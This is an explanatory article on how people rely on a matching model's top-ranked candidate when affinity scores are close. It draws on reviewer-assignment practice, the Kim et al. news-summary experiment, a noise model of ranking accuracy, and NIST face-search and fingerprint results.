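# How people use a matching model's top-ranked candidate when the scores are close

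## How matching models rank candidates and where people decide

A matching model is a computer program that scores how well each candidate fits a query and ranks the candidates from best to worst. For example, the query might be a paper that needs reviewers, and the candidates might be researchers who could review it. The score is called the affinity score (some authors call it a similarity score), and a higher score means a closer match. In most uses where a mistake matters, the model produces a short ranked list, called the candidate list, and a person makes the final choice from it.

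Taking the top-ranked candidate usually works when it scores far above the rest, but often fails when several candidates score about the same. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, built a test in which a person who always took the top-ranked candidate would have been right on 100% of the easy questions and 33.3% of the hard ones.

Several fields work this way. Journals and conferences use matching models to find reviewers for papers. Recruiters use them to search and filter job applicants. Instructors and ethics boards use them to find texts that a suspect text may have copied. Forensic laboratories search a database for fingerprints similar to one from a crime scene, and an examiner then compares the listed prints with it. A face search does the same with a photograph. Peer review is the best worked example because its platforms publish a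 good deal about how they compute and display scores.

### From a paper to a ranked list

Suppose a paper on a new optimisation method for deep learning arrives at a journal. A language model turns its title and abstract into a vector, which is simply a long list of numbers. Training has tuned the model so that texts on related subjects get similar vectors. The same model turns each reviewer's past papers into vectors as well, and the software then compares the two sides. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

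cos(p, r) = (p · r) / (|p| × |r|)

Here p is the paper's vector and r is the reviewer's. The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

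Vectors in practice have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the paper's vector is (4, 3), which has length 5, and the vectors for three reviewers are A (12, 5), B (3, 4) and C (5, 12).

- A: (4×12 + 3×5) / (5×13) = 63/65 ≈ 0.97
- B: (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- C: (4×5 + 3×12) / (5×13) = 56/65 ≈ 0.86

Sorted by score, the candidate list runs A, B, C, and A is the top-ranked candidate.

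If the first entry measured optimisation theory and the second deep learning, A would lean further towards theory than the paper does, and B further towards deep learning. (Entries in real vectors don't have such clear meanings.) Their vectors differ from the paper's by almost the same angle in opposite directions, so they get almost the same score. An editor who mainly wants someone to check the proofs would care a great deal which of them reviews the paper, but the scores of 0.97 and 0.96 don't show which one leans towards theory.

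A reviewer usually has many papers, and the software has to combine them into a single score. OpenReview, a platform that runs reviewing for many conferences and journals, lets organisers adjust this step. Its guide *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually* includes settings that count some publications double and give preprints less weight. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) tells reviewers in its *Frequently Asked Questions* to delete from their OpenReview profile any publications that they don't want to affect their assignments. The score is therefore based on a profile that may not describe the reviewer well.

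Large conferences also use an automated assignment step before people review the matches. According to *Into the Unknown* (2023), most automated systems assign reviewers to papers to maximize the sum of the affinity scores. Area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers, can then check the assignments and swap reviewers. At a journal, where papers arrive one at a time, an editor can pick reviewers directly from the ranked list.

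### Why the choice stays with a person

Nobody could match papers to reviewers by reading everything. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for natural language processing conferences, reported 17,087 submissions, 10,636 reviewers and 1,424 area chairs in a single cycle in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). That makes about 182 million possible pairs of paper and reviewer. Submissions to TMLR are also growing fast. It used to receive 500 in about 60 days and now receives as many in 19, according to Jessica (2026) in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*.

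Kim and colleagues give two reasons for having a person make the final decision instead of the software. Some errors have such serious consequences that they call for human oversight, and a human expert often has knowledge that the model lacks.

The harm from a bad match in peer review is easy to underestimate because the match looks like a minor clerical error. In *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) cite an older warning that one incompetent review can ruin a paper or grant application, and with it the author's career.

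ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024) give a reasonable list of what the matching model leaves out. The affinity score reflects only how much the submission's content overlaps with the reviewer's own papers. The area chair is responsible for checking that at least one reviewer is past the student stage, that the reviewers come from different institutions and places, and that a resubmitted paper goes back to its earlier reviewers unless the authors have asked for new ones. The guidelines also warn that automatic assignment may be poor in two catch-all subject areas, "NLP Applications" and "Machine Learning for NLP", where chairs may want to check the assignments more closely. A chair may override the system's subject matching to assign a reviewer who knows the topic and seems willing.

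The data don't capture willingness. A publication record lists what someone worked on some years ago, which can be a poor guide to what they would be keen to read today.

### What users think of bare scores

For *What Factors Should Paper-Reviewer Assignments Rely On?*, Jakobsen and Rogers (2022) surveyed 30 area chairs, 77 reviewers and 73 authors in natural language processing in late 2021. People in this field understand better than most how text-similarity scores are produced.

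Six area chairs, a fifth of the total, found affinity scores "not very useful" or "not useful at all". No other kind of information about reviewers drew as many low ratings. But affinity scores also ranked among the most useful kinds, alongside links to reviewers' profiles and reviewers' bids (their statements of which papers they would like to review). In their introduction, Kim and colleagues cite the low ratings but not the high ranking. Together, the two results suggest that chairs disagree about the scores rather than reject them.

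The other question went worse for the scores. All three groups rated how important seven factors are for a good match:

| Factor | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Reviewer has worked on the same task | 3.95 |
| Reviewer bid on the paper | 3.85 |
| Reviewer has worked with the same method | 3.72 |
| Reviewer has written the same type of paper | 3.32 |
| Area chair knows and trusts the reviewer | 3.11 |
| Reviewer has worked with the same kind of data | 2.81 |
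| The affinity score is high | 1.99 |

On this scale, 1 means "not important" and 5 means "extremely important". The survey counted "not sure" as 0, which lowers the averages, but excluding those answers doesn't change the order. Among area chairs alone, the affinity score averaged 2.13, still the lowest of the seven.

A high score is supposed to summarize facts like those listed above it in the table, such as "has worked on the same task". Respondents seem to want the facts themselves, which they can check and weigh, while a score of 0.90 alone gives them nothing to check. This fits the survey's finding that about half of the area chairs complained of too little information about reviewers.

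Jakobsen and Rogers acknowledge that the sample was small and that people with a grievance were more likely to answer. Respondents were also judging the systems of 2019 to 2021, and OpenReview now recommends a newer model.

### The editor's list at TMLR

Kim and colleagues describe how an editor at TMLR, the journal that published their paper, assigned reviewers in 2023. The editor saw every reviewer without a conflict of interest, sorted by affinity score, and could click on a name to see the reviewer's website or publications. The editor had to use this information to assign three reviewers.

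The *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) counted 2,026 reviewers in the journal's pool. An editor with a week to make the assignment won't read that many profiles, so in practice the editor considers only the reviewers sorted to the top of the list.

TMLR still computes affinity scores between papers and reviewers. According to its FAQ as of June 2026, an editor who has approved a submission for review cannot assign anyone until the system has finished computing them. Neither the FAQ nor TMLR's guidelines for editors specifies how the list of reviewers is ordered. The journal runs on OpenReview, whose general guide *How to modify the proposed assignments* describes a screen that shows each reviewer's affinity score and has an "Order By" menu that includes that score. ACL Rolling Review's area chairs have the same option. A TMLR editor can therefore most likely still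 sort the list by affinity score, though it may not be sorted that way by default.

Editors can bypass the ranking by searching for a reviewer by name, inviting somebody from outside the pool or accepting a volunteer. Sometimes they have to pass over the top-ranked candidate, because TMLR tells them to avoid reviewers who have filled their annual quota, as well as those who still owe a review and haven't agreed to take on another.

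### An order without odds

OpenReview's scores run from 0 to 1 but are not probabilities, so a score of 0.97 does not mean there is a 97% chance that reviewer A is the right choice.

In the worked example, the three scores were 0.97, 0.96 and 0.86, which add up to 2.79. If they were the chances that each reviewer is the best of the three, they would add up to 1. If a fourth reviewer who fits the paper perfectly joined the pool, A's chance of being the best choice would fall sharply, but A's score would stay at 0.97 because the formula uses only A and the paper. Turning the score into a probability would require a record of how often reviewers with such scores turned out to be good choices, and the calculation includes no such record.

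The scores put candidates in order, but the order can be wrong. Stelmakh and colleagues asked 58 researchers to rate their own expertise on papers they had read, collecting 477 ratings, and then tested whether several scoring algorithms could tell which of two papers a given researcher was better qualified to review. (An editor has the reverse problem of choosing among reviewers for one paper.) The error rates differed between two situations that look the same in a ranked list. The algorithms got the order wrong 12% to 30% of the time when the researcher's expertise on the two papers differed widely, and 36% to 43% of the time when the researcher knew both papers well. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

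An editor can also look at the score gap. When the right answer is known, as in an experiment, this is the difference in score between the correct candidate and a wrong one. An editor doesn't know the right answer, so they have to use the difference between first and second place, which in the example is 0.97 minus 0.96, or 0.01. Without B in the pool, A would have led C by 0.11, and the editor would have had better grounds for stopping at the first candidate. There is no general rule for how large a gap is enough. Squaring every score would keep the order the same but change all the gaps, so a gap of 0.05 from one model may mean something quite different from 0.05 from another.

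*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives the standard terms for two mistakes a person can make when working from such a list. Over-reliance is accepting the model's recommendation when it is wrong, as when the editor assigns A because A came first, but B is the better reviewer. Under-reliance is rejecting the recommendation when it is right, as when A is the better reviewer, but the editor chooses C, whose name is more familiar.

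How often an editor agrees with the model doesn't show whether they rely on it too much or too little. An editor who accepts every recommendation will never reject a correct one. Accepting everything causes errors only when the model is wrong, so the editor's record will look excellent as long as the model is right.

Both terms also assume that there is a right answer to compare with. In fingerprint matching there is one, because a fingerprint either came from a given finger or it didn't. The right answer is less clear in reviewer assignment, and Jakobsen and Rogers doubt that even human experts can tell which assignment is best. To measure over-reliance, an experimenter needs queries with one known answer. Kim and colleagues used news summaries and asked people to pick out the article that each summary came from.

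## The experiment that measured easy and hard questions

News stories are an odd substitute for reviewers, but Kim and colleagues chose them mainly for practical reasons. Editors and area chairs are hard to recruit, conference software is complicated to build on, and it takes a long time to find out how an assignment went. But almost any adult can match a summary to a news story.

In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe another study by their research group, in which professional fraud analysts judged real online purchases. That study was awkward to run because the analysts had to fit it around their daily work. For peer review, the group therefore started with a simpler task and people who were easier to find, which Chen and Talwalkar call a proxy task and proxy users. Nihar Shah, a peer-review expert and one of the peer-review paper's five authors,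 helped design the task.

Each question consists of a short summary and three news articles, one of which is the summary's source. Each article has an affinity score. The texts come from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, a collection of news articles with human-written summaries that researchers use to develop summarization software. Kim and colleagues used only three articles per question to keep the task simple, though real candidate lists are often longer.

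The scores come from DistilBART, a compact language model from 2020 with extra training on the same dataset. Each score is the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the summary and the article.

### Building a question with one right answer

Kim and colleagues made each question by drawing a summary and its article, the correct candidate, from the dataset. The two wrong candidates were the other articles in the dataset that the model scored highest for affinity with the summary.

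This is fairly realistic, since a real candidate list also consists of high scorers. But the list here always includes the correct article, while a real list could omit it if the model ranked it too low in the whole dataset.

The news dataset often has several articles about the same event, and a short summary may fit all of them. In those cases the researchers edited the summary by hand, adding information that appears only in the correct article.

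Finally, they inspected the questions and sorted them into two sets. The three articles in an easy question cover different topics or events, while those in a hard question share a topic and differ only in small details. The labels describe the articles, but the score gap was also smaller on the hard questions.

Kim and colleagues measured that gap in a way that slightly favors the model. For each question, they took the largest difference between the correct article's score and a wrong article's score. If the correct article scores 0.81 and the wrong ones score 0.80 and 0.70, the measured gap is 0.11, even though the closest competitor is only 0.01 away. The measure also ignores direction, so a gap of 0.11 could mean the correct article is ahead or behind. Even so, the gaps are small for both easy and hard questions. The axis of the chart that shows them runs only to about 0.15.

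### Three articles about one volcano

One hard question concerns the Calbuco volcano in Chile. In the original summary, the volcano had already erupted twice that week and covered some places in about 23½ inches of ash. Authorities had issued an alert for two towns, and there was a 12-mile exclusion zone. All three candidate articles report roughly these facts.

Kim and colleagues rewrote the summary. They kept the alert and the two eruptions, which they now described as happening "in 24 hours", but dropped the ash and the exclusion zone. They also added that volcanic flows had raised river levels, forcing thousands of residents to leave their homes as a precaution.

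| Detail | Correct article | First wrong article | Second wrong article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eruptions | Yes | Yes, followed by a third | Yes |
| Ash about two feet deep | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red alert for Puerto Montt and Puerto Varas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12-mile exclusion zone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rising rivers force people to leave | Yes | No | No |

The last row determines the answer. A careful reader might rule out the first wrong article without it, because that article reports a third eruption. The second wrong article is harder to reject because it has the two eruptions in 24 hours and the alert for the same two towns. Its only fault is that it doesn't mention the rivers.

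The correct article mentions the rivers only after the eruptions, the ash, the alert and the exclusion zone. The opening paragraphs of all three articles cover the same volcano and give a reader no good way to choose between them. A reader who starts with the correct article can stop on reaching the rivers, but one who starts with a wrong article has to notice that the rivers are missing, which is generally harder than noticing that they are there.

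### Who took part and what they earned

Kim and colleagues recruited 275 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. About 60% were between 21 and 40 years old, and 19% were students. All had approval ratings of at least 90% on the site.

Participants first read instructions and tried two sample questions with no time limit. They then saw the correct answers and the reasons for them. Next, they answered 16 questions in one sitting, 4 easy and 12 hard, in random order. They had three minutes for each question before the next one appeared automatically. Two further questions checked whether they were paying attention. The researchers excluded the four people who failed, which left 271.

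Each person was randomly assigned to one of five groups. The control group saw the summary, the articles and the affinity scores. Each of the other four groups also saw a different kind of highlighting in the articles. Two kinds raised accuracy on the hard questions and two lowered it.

Every group had the scores, so the experiment can't show whether seeing them helped or hurt. A group with only the summary and the articles might have done better or worse than the control group on hard questions.

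Each participant received $3.15 plus a bonus for each correct answer, which depended on how quickly they answered. The amounts in cents in the table below assume that the $3.15 is split equally across the 16 questions, or about 20 cents each.

| Time taken to answer correctly | Bonus as a share of the question's base pay | Approximate bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 50% | 9.8 cents |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 40% | 7.9 cents |
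| 60 to 90 seconds | 30% | 5.9 cents |
| 90 to 120 seconds | 20% | 3.9 cents |
| Over 120 seconds | 0% | Nothing |

Wrong answers earned no bonus. A participant who got everything right in under 30 seconds a question would have gone home with about $4.73.

These payments reward both accuracy and speed, which matters for interpreting the results. On a hard question, someone who immediately clicks the top-ranked article is right a third of the time and earns an average bonus of about 3.3 cents. Someone who reads for 45 seconds and is right 46.6% of the time, as the control group was, earns an average of about 3.7 cents, less than half a cent more.

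Being thorough could pay better. A participant who took 80 seconds to find the rivers and was then certain of the answer would earn 5.9 cents. But the base payment was the same however long people took, so slow readers earned less per hour, and answers given in the last of the three permitted minutes earned no bonus.

Kim and colleagues set the time limit to imitate the pressure that people who make such decisions often face. That seems reasonable, but an editor with a week to assign reviewers faces a different kind of pressure from a participant with three minutes and a bonus that shrinks every 30 seconds. Participants might well have scored higher with more time and a flat bonus for correct answers.

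### The results with scores alone

It helps to have a name for the hypothetical person who always picks the top-ranked candidate. Call this person a full follower.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a full follower | 100% | 33.3% |
| Accuracy of the control group | Slightly under 100% | 46.6% |
| Control group's average time per question | 34.4 seconds | 41.7 seconds |

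For the first row, Kim and colleagues calculated how often the article with the highest affinity score was the correct one, which involves no human behaviour. On the hard questions, it was correct 33.3% of the time, no better than picking one of the three articles at random.

That number does not represent close cases in general, because the researchers hand-picked the hard questions for having articles that are difficult to tell apart, and the wrong articles were the highest scorers available. In other close cases, the model has some information for telling the candidates apart. For example, the algorithms that Stelmakh and colleagues tested still did somewhat better than guessing on pairs of papers that a researcher knew well.

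The percentages may also be based on few questions. Each participant answered 12 hard questions, but Kim and colleagues don't report how many were in the pool. If everyone saw the same 12, then 33.3% means the model got 4 right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The perfect score on easy questions might likewise mean 4 out of 4. If the pool was much larger, both figures are more reliable.

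The real people in the control group averaged 46.6%, or about 5.6 correct answers out of 12, compared with 4 for a full follower. Kim and colleagues' planned tests all compared a group with highlighting to the control group, so none of them tested this difference. It can be checked roughly using their sample-size calculation, which treated a difference of 10 percentage points as half a standard deviation. That implies a standard deviation of about 20 points in individual accuracy. For a group of about 54 people, the standard error of the average is then 20/√54, or about 2.7 points. The control group beat the full follower by 13.3 points, nearly five standard errors, so luck in who happened to sign up is a poor explanation for the difference.

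If the participants had simply followed the model, they would have scored 33.3%. They scored 46.6%, so some of them must have read the articles and found details that settled the question. If they did no better than chance on questions where they found no such detail, they would have had to find one on about one question in five, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.467. This is only a rough estimate of how much reading helped, because people rarely divide so neatly into knowing and guessing.

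Accuracy doesn't show how often people chose the top-ranked article. A person who always follows the model and a person who always guesses have the same expected score on these questions, and 46.6% is compatible with quite different amounts of following. Kim and colleagues report accuracy, response times and questionnaire answers, but not how often participants chose the highest-scoring article, which a tally of the individual choices would show. They have released the code for the study.

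The control group's accuracy on the easy questions appears only as a bar in a chart, slightly below the model's 100%. The top-ranked article was always correct on these questions, so anyone who picked a wrong article had rejected a correct recommendation. The researchers did not preregister any test on the easy questions, meaning they did not commit to one before collecting the data. They explain that extra tests would have required many more participants, and that they cared more about the hard questions, where people are more likely to need help. They conclude from overlapping confidence intervals that the five groups did not differ significantly on the easy questions.

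Participants in the control group spent only 7.3 seconds longer on a hard question than on an easy one, and they used less than a quarter of the three minutes available. Few people can read three news articles in 41.7 seconds, so most participants must have skimmed, or stopped reading once an article seemed good enough.

### From news articles to reviewers

It isn't obvious whether the 46.6% would be higher or lower for an editor choosing reviewers. The participants had no special knowledge of volcanoes or anything else in the news, whereas an editor may know that a reviewer has recently changed fields. But an editor also has far more to read than three news articles, and a reviewer's publications are harder to skim.

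The other obstacle is that each question in the experiment has a single right answer. A TMLR editor assigns three reviewers, and several people in the pool may be well qualified. Choosing the second-best reviewer may then do little harm, whereas in the experiment a near miss counts as a complete failure. An editor's list may also contain nobody suitable. Kim and colleagues suggest relaxing their assumption to allow questions with several right answers or none.

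Chen and Talwalkar warn that even a proxy task designed with an expert requires careful thought about whether its results carry over to the real task, and they planned to move to more realistic tests in peer review. As a first step, the published paper describes a tool for comparing a submission with a reviewer's past work. A few colleagues used it to rate five matches between papers and reviewers. They mostly liked the tool, but the trial was informal and had no control group. Kim and colleagues name a controlled study with experts as a next step.

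Nobody appears to have published that study or a replication of the original. The publication list of Kim, the paper's first author, includes no follow-up.

The experiment used a 2020 model, DistilBART, in a version tuned to write summaries. A current model might well rank the correct article first more often, but nobody seems to have rerun the questions with one.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the difficulty remains. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested similarity measures, including current embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, on news articles. Independent reports of an event scored nearly as similar to an original article as rewrites of that article did. Depending on the measure, median cosine similarity was between 0.84 and 0.94 for the independent reports and between 0.89 and 0.98 for the rewrites. Because articles about the same event still end up close together,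 small score gaps are likely, but a better model could still put the right article first by a small margin.

*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) found that embedding models, regardless of size, often struggled to match a short phrase about a specific thing or event to the image caption that mentioned it. After training aimed at this weakness, a model with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) outperformed the best model with 7 billion.

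One of today's large language models could read all three Calbuco articles, check each for the rising rivers, and probably get the question right. But a matching model that compares two vectors has to compress each text first, and the deciding detail may have very little effect on the result.

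## Why the top score says little when scores are close

In the Calbuco question, a single fact, the rising rivers, separated the correct article from its closest alternative. But the articles also differed in length, wording and other content, all of which affect an affinity score. These differences can easily outweigh one fact, so a wrong article may come first.

### Fit plus noise

A simple model shows how often this should happen. It treats each affinity score as the sum of a true value, which reflects how well the candidate fits the query, and noise, which covers everything else. A matching model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the noise usually doesn't change between runs, but nobody can separate it from the true value by looking at the score.

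Suppose the noise is normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ (roughly its typical size), and the right candidate's true value is higher than each wrong candidate's by δ. The results then depend only on d = δ/σ, the right candidate's advantage relative to the noise.

With two candidates, the calculation has three steps.

1. Subtract the wrong candidate's score from the right one's. The result is δ on average, but the noise in both scores makes it vary.
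2. Work out how much it varies. When two independent sources of noise combine, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The difference therefore has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.41σ.
3. Find how often the difference is above zero, because that is when the right candidate comes first. The answer is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

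If the advantage equals the noise, then d = 1, d/√2 is about 0.71, and the right candidate comes first 76% of the time.

With three candidates, the right one has to beat two rivals. Measure all scores in units of σ, starting from the wrong candidates' true value. If the right candidate scores x, each rival has a chance Φ(x) of scoring lower, so the chance that both do is Φ(x)². Averaging this over all the scores that the right candidate might get gives:

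P(right candidate comes first) = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)² dx

φ is the height of the standard bell curve, so φ(x − d) shows how likely each value of x is. For a longer list, the exponent changes from 2 to the number of rivals.

| Advantage divided by noise (d) | Two candidates | Three candidates | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 48% | 20% |
| 1 | 76% | 63% | 34% |
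| 2 | 92% | 87% | 67% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% | 90% |

The percentages show how often the top-ranked candidate is the right one. When d is 0, the ranking is no better than a random draw. When d is 3, a full follower does well even with ten candidates.

The 33.3% result on the hard questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment matches the row for d = 0. But if there were only 12 hard questions, the result would also be compatible with d = 1, so the scores may have carried some information about the right answer.

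The model simplifies real scores by treating every wrong candidate as equally wrong and the noise in each score as independent of the noise in the others. Three articles about one volcano, for example, share much of their vocabulary, which probably raises all three scores together. This shared noise cancels out when one score is subtracted from another, so σ should represent only the noise that differs between candidates.

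### From three scores to three chances

The table gives averages over many lists. Someone with a single list needs to know how likely each candidate is to be correct, given the scores. The same model gives these probabilities if every candidate is equally likely before the scores are considered and the list includes the correct one.

Take one candidate and compare two possibilities. If it is right, its score comes from a bell curve centred δ higher than if it is wrong. The height of a bell curve at a score s is proportional to exp(−(s − centre)²/2σ²). Dividing the height of the "right" curve by the height of the "wrong" curve cancels the squares of s, which leaves exp(δs/σ²) multiplied by a constant that is the same for every candidate. Each candidate's chance is therefore proportional to:

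exp(δs/σ²)

To turn these weights into percentages, divide each one by their sum.

Kim and colleagues give an example that fits this calculation, with a summary about Yarmouk, a Palestinian refugee camp near Damascus. According to the summary, the head of the UN agency for Palestinian refugees will visit the camp on Saturday, militant groups control the camp, and fighting has engulfed it since December 2012. The three articles score 0.75, 0.73 and 0.72. All three report the militants and the fighting, but only the first reports the visit.

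The paper doesn't give δ or σ, so the values here are invented. Setting both to 0.05 makes δ/σ² equal to 20. Only differences between scores matter, so the top article can have a weight of 1.

| Score | Distance from the top | Weight | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 45% |
| 0.73 | 0.02 | exp(−0.4) ≈ 0.67 | 30% |
| 0.72 | 0.03 | exp(−0.6) ≈ 0.55 | 25% |

The top article is the best single choice, yet it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the scores were 0.75, 0.45 and 0.40 instead, its chance would be above 99%. (With these invented values, so wide a gap would be rare. Lists like that usually come from queries where the right candidate has a much larger advantage, which would make it more certain still.)

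The top article was the right one, since it alone reports the visit. Close scores mean that the answer is uncertain, but the top-ranked candidate will still be right in a good share of such cases. Someone who rejected it whenever the scores were close would do worse than someone who always accepted it, unless they had a good reason to prefer another candidate.

The percentages depend heavily on the noise level σ, which is invented. The same three scores would give the top article a 90% chance if σ were 0.02 and a 36% chance if it were 0.10. A lead of 0.02 can therefore be strong evidence from one matching model and almost worthless from another, and only a record of a model's past results can show which it is.

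Outside knowledge also matters much more when scores are close. Suppose a reader of the Yarmouk articles had reason to think, before seeing any scores, that the second article was twice as likely as either of the others. Its weight would double to 1.34, making it more likely than the first article, 46% to 35%. With scores of 0.75, 0.45 and 0.40, the same outside knowledge would still leave the first article above 99%. An editor's vague memory that a reviewer has changed fields could reasonably decide a close case, but it shouldn't overturn a wide lead from a matching model with so little noise.

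### Where close rivals come from

A candidate list contains the candidates with the highest scores, so the wrong ones on it are those that most resemble the right one. Forensic examiners call such a candidate a close non-match. Wrong candidates picked at random would rarely cause trouble, since a random news article has nothing to do with Yarmouk.

Researchers who train matching models run into the same problem. In *MERIT*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an existing matching model to find the five highest-scoring reviewers for each paper. Random pairs of papers and reviewers would have been of little use as training data because most of the reviewers would have been obviously unsuitable. The five top-scoring reviewers all tended to work on related topics, and the new model had to learn which of them were really suitable.

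When candidates are selected by score, a wrong one can get onto the list because it resembles the right one, because noise happened to raise its score, or both. The scores of wrong candidates on the list are therefore more inflated by noise, on average, than those of wrong candidates in general.

The top score is less reliable in a larger database because the best-scoring wrong candidate tends to score higher. If the scores of wrong candidates follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard deviations above their average, and the highest of a million about 4.9. A right candidate whose true value is 3 standard deviations above the average wrong one would come first 97% of the time against two wrong candidates picked at random, but less than half the time against 1,000.

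Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues (2014) write in *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* that the larger a fingerprint database grows, the more likely a search is to return a close non-match, which makes the examiner's job harder. Some databases already held tens of millions of prints. The researchers expect that false matches by examiners may become more common as a result, although their study did not measure this. A larger database is also more likely to contain the person who left the print, which is a reason not to shrink it.

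How much a larger database matters depends on how far the right candidate usually scores above the others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-search software on police photographs. In its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the most accurate algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.26% of searches of a database of 640,000 people. With 12 million people, nearly 19 times as many, the failure rate rose only to 0.31%.

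Most right matches scored higher than the lookalikes, even though lookalikes became more common in the larger database and their scores were extreme for wrong matches. Good photographs of the same face give the right candidate a lead of many standard deviations, but a news article that differs from the other candidates by one fact has hardly any lead.

### When the best match has a weak score

According to NIST, for at least 5% of images, a face search often ranks the right person first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones. A human examiner then has to compare the photographs.

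The person in the photograph may not be in the database, but software that always returns a list of candidates will return one anyway. The examiner therefore needs to know whether the top score is higher than a stranger could get. This is a somewhat different problem from a narrow gap between first and second place, because the top-ranked candidate can score well above the rest of the list and still score no higher than a stranger could.

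In NIST's tests on a database of 12 million people, many with several photographs, one leading algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.14% of searches. NIST also ran searches with a minimum score, set high enough that only 1 in 1,000 searches for people outside the database would return anybody. The most accurate algorithm under that rule missed the right person in 7.9% of searches. In most of those misses, the right person was probably at the top of the list, but with a score that a lookalike could have reached.

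Ageing and poor photographs lower the scores of right matches, which is one reason they overlap with the scores of wrong ones. One of Microsoft's algorithms failed to put the right person first in 0.3% of searches when the photographs were taken within two years of each other, and in 1.6% when they were taken 14 to 18 years apart. Another Microsoft algorithm failed on 0.3% of police photographs and 3.3% of press and amateur pictures.

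Lookalikes and twins raise the scores of wrong matches. If a database contains only one of two twins, a search for the other will typically put the wrong twin first, often with a score above even a strict minimum, particularly if the twins are identical. An examiner could not tell from the ranking or the score that the match was wrong.

These results come from algorithms that companies submitted in 2018, and the software has improved a great deal since. NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of searches under a limit on false alarms, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). That limit may differ from the one used for the 7.9% figure, but the difference between the two rates is large enough to suggest that the overlap has shrunk considerably.

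Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* reports that, in NIST's August 2025 results, an algorithm from the American company ROC had a miss rate of "just below 0.001 percent" when searching 1.6 million faces. The correct figure is probably just below 0.001 as a fraction, or 0.1%, which would be in line with other leading results.

In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned vendor, announced that it had come first in NIST's search of 12 million people. It also cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. NIST's estimate that 5% of images give weak scores is therefore probably too high for the best current software, though it may still hold for older systems that police forces have not replaced.

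### How often algorithms order reviewers correctly

Reviewer matching is much further from perfect. To separate wide differences in expertise from narrow ones, Stelmakh and colleagues used their researchers' self-ratings, which ran from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. They formed pairs of papers that the same researcher had rated and selected two groups:

- 261 easy pairs, in which the researcher's expertise was at least 4 on one paper and at most 2 on the other
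- 417 hard pairs, in which it was at least 4 on both papers but not equal

The labels depend only on the researchers' ratings. The algorithms' scores played no part in them.

| Algorithm | Easy pairs in the right order | Hard pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 70% | 57% |
| ACL's algorithm | 78% | 62% |
| TPMS, titles and abstracts | 80% | 62% |
| TPMS, full text | 84% | 64% |
| SPECTER | 85% | 57% |
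| SPECTER+MFR | 88% | 60% |

TPMS, the Toronto Paper Matching System, is the simplest of these. It compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight. The others use language models, and two of them, SPECTER and SPECTER+MFR, were trained on citations between scientific papers.

SPECTER+MFR was best on easy pairs but no better than TPMS on hard ones. Each accuracy on hard pairs could be off by 6 to 8 percentage points, which is too much to rank the algorithms. Still, being better at recognising a paper's field doesn't seem to make a model better at choosing between two papers in that field.

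Applied to these accuracies, the two-candidate formula gives a d between about 0.7 and 1.7 for the easy pairs and between about 0.25 and 0.5 for the hard pairs. If an editor had three reviewers as close as the hard pairs, the top-ranked one would be the best of them roughly 40% to 48% of the time. This is a rough guide, since the pairs consist of papers, not reviewers.

Two features of the data could make the algorithms look worse than they are. First, Stelmakh and colleagues encouraged participants to include papers that an algorithm might misjudge. For example, word matching could wrongly send a paper on how information spreads in social networks to an expert in information theory. Second, the two ratings in a hard pair can be 4 and 4.25. People can't judge their own expertise that finely, so some of the apparent errors on hard pairs may be errors in the ratings.

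### What newer models have changed

In *RATE*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a more recent test called LR-Bench. They emailed researchers about papers from 2024 and 2025 and collected 1,055 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well they knew the subject. Some papers were rated by more than one researcher, so LR-Bench can also test how well a model chooses between two reviewers, as an editor must.

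Their matching model, also called RATE, uses a large language model to extract keywords from each of a reviewer's recent papers. It keeps repeated keywords, so a reviewer's main subjects count for more than a topic they wrote about once. An embedding model then compares the keywords with the submitted paper.

MERIT is a later model by the same four researchers. They first trained a language model to list the kinds of expertise a paper requires and to check a reviewer's publications against the list. That model was too slow to run on every pair of paper and reviewer, so they used its decisions to train an embedding model, which is much faster.

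MERIT and RATE each ranked the better-qualified of two reviewers first in 75% of the LR-Bench test pairs. TPMS, which is more than a decade old, did so in 66%. There were only about 150 pairs, so the margin of error is around 7 points. Yang and colleagues report 76.8% for MERIT and 75.6% for RATE on the reverse task, ranking two papers for one reviewer.

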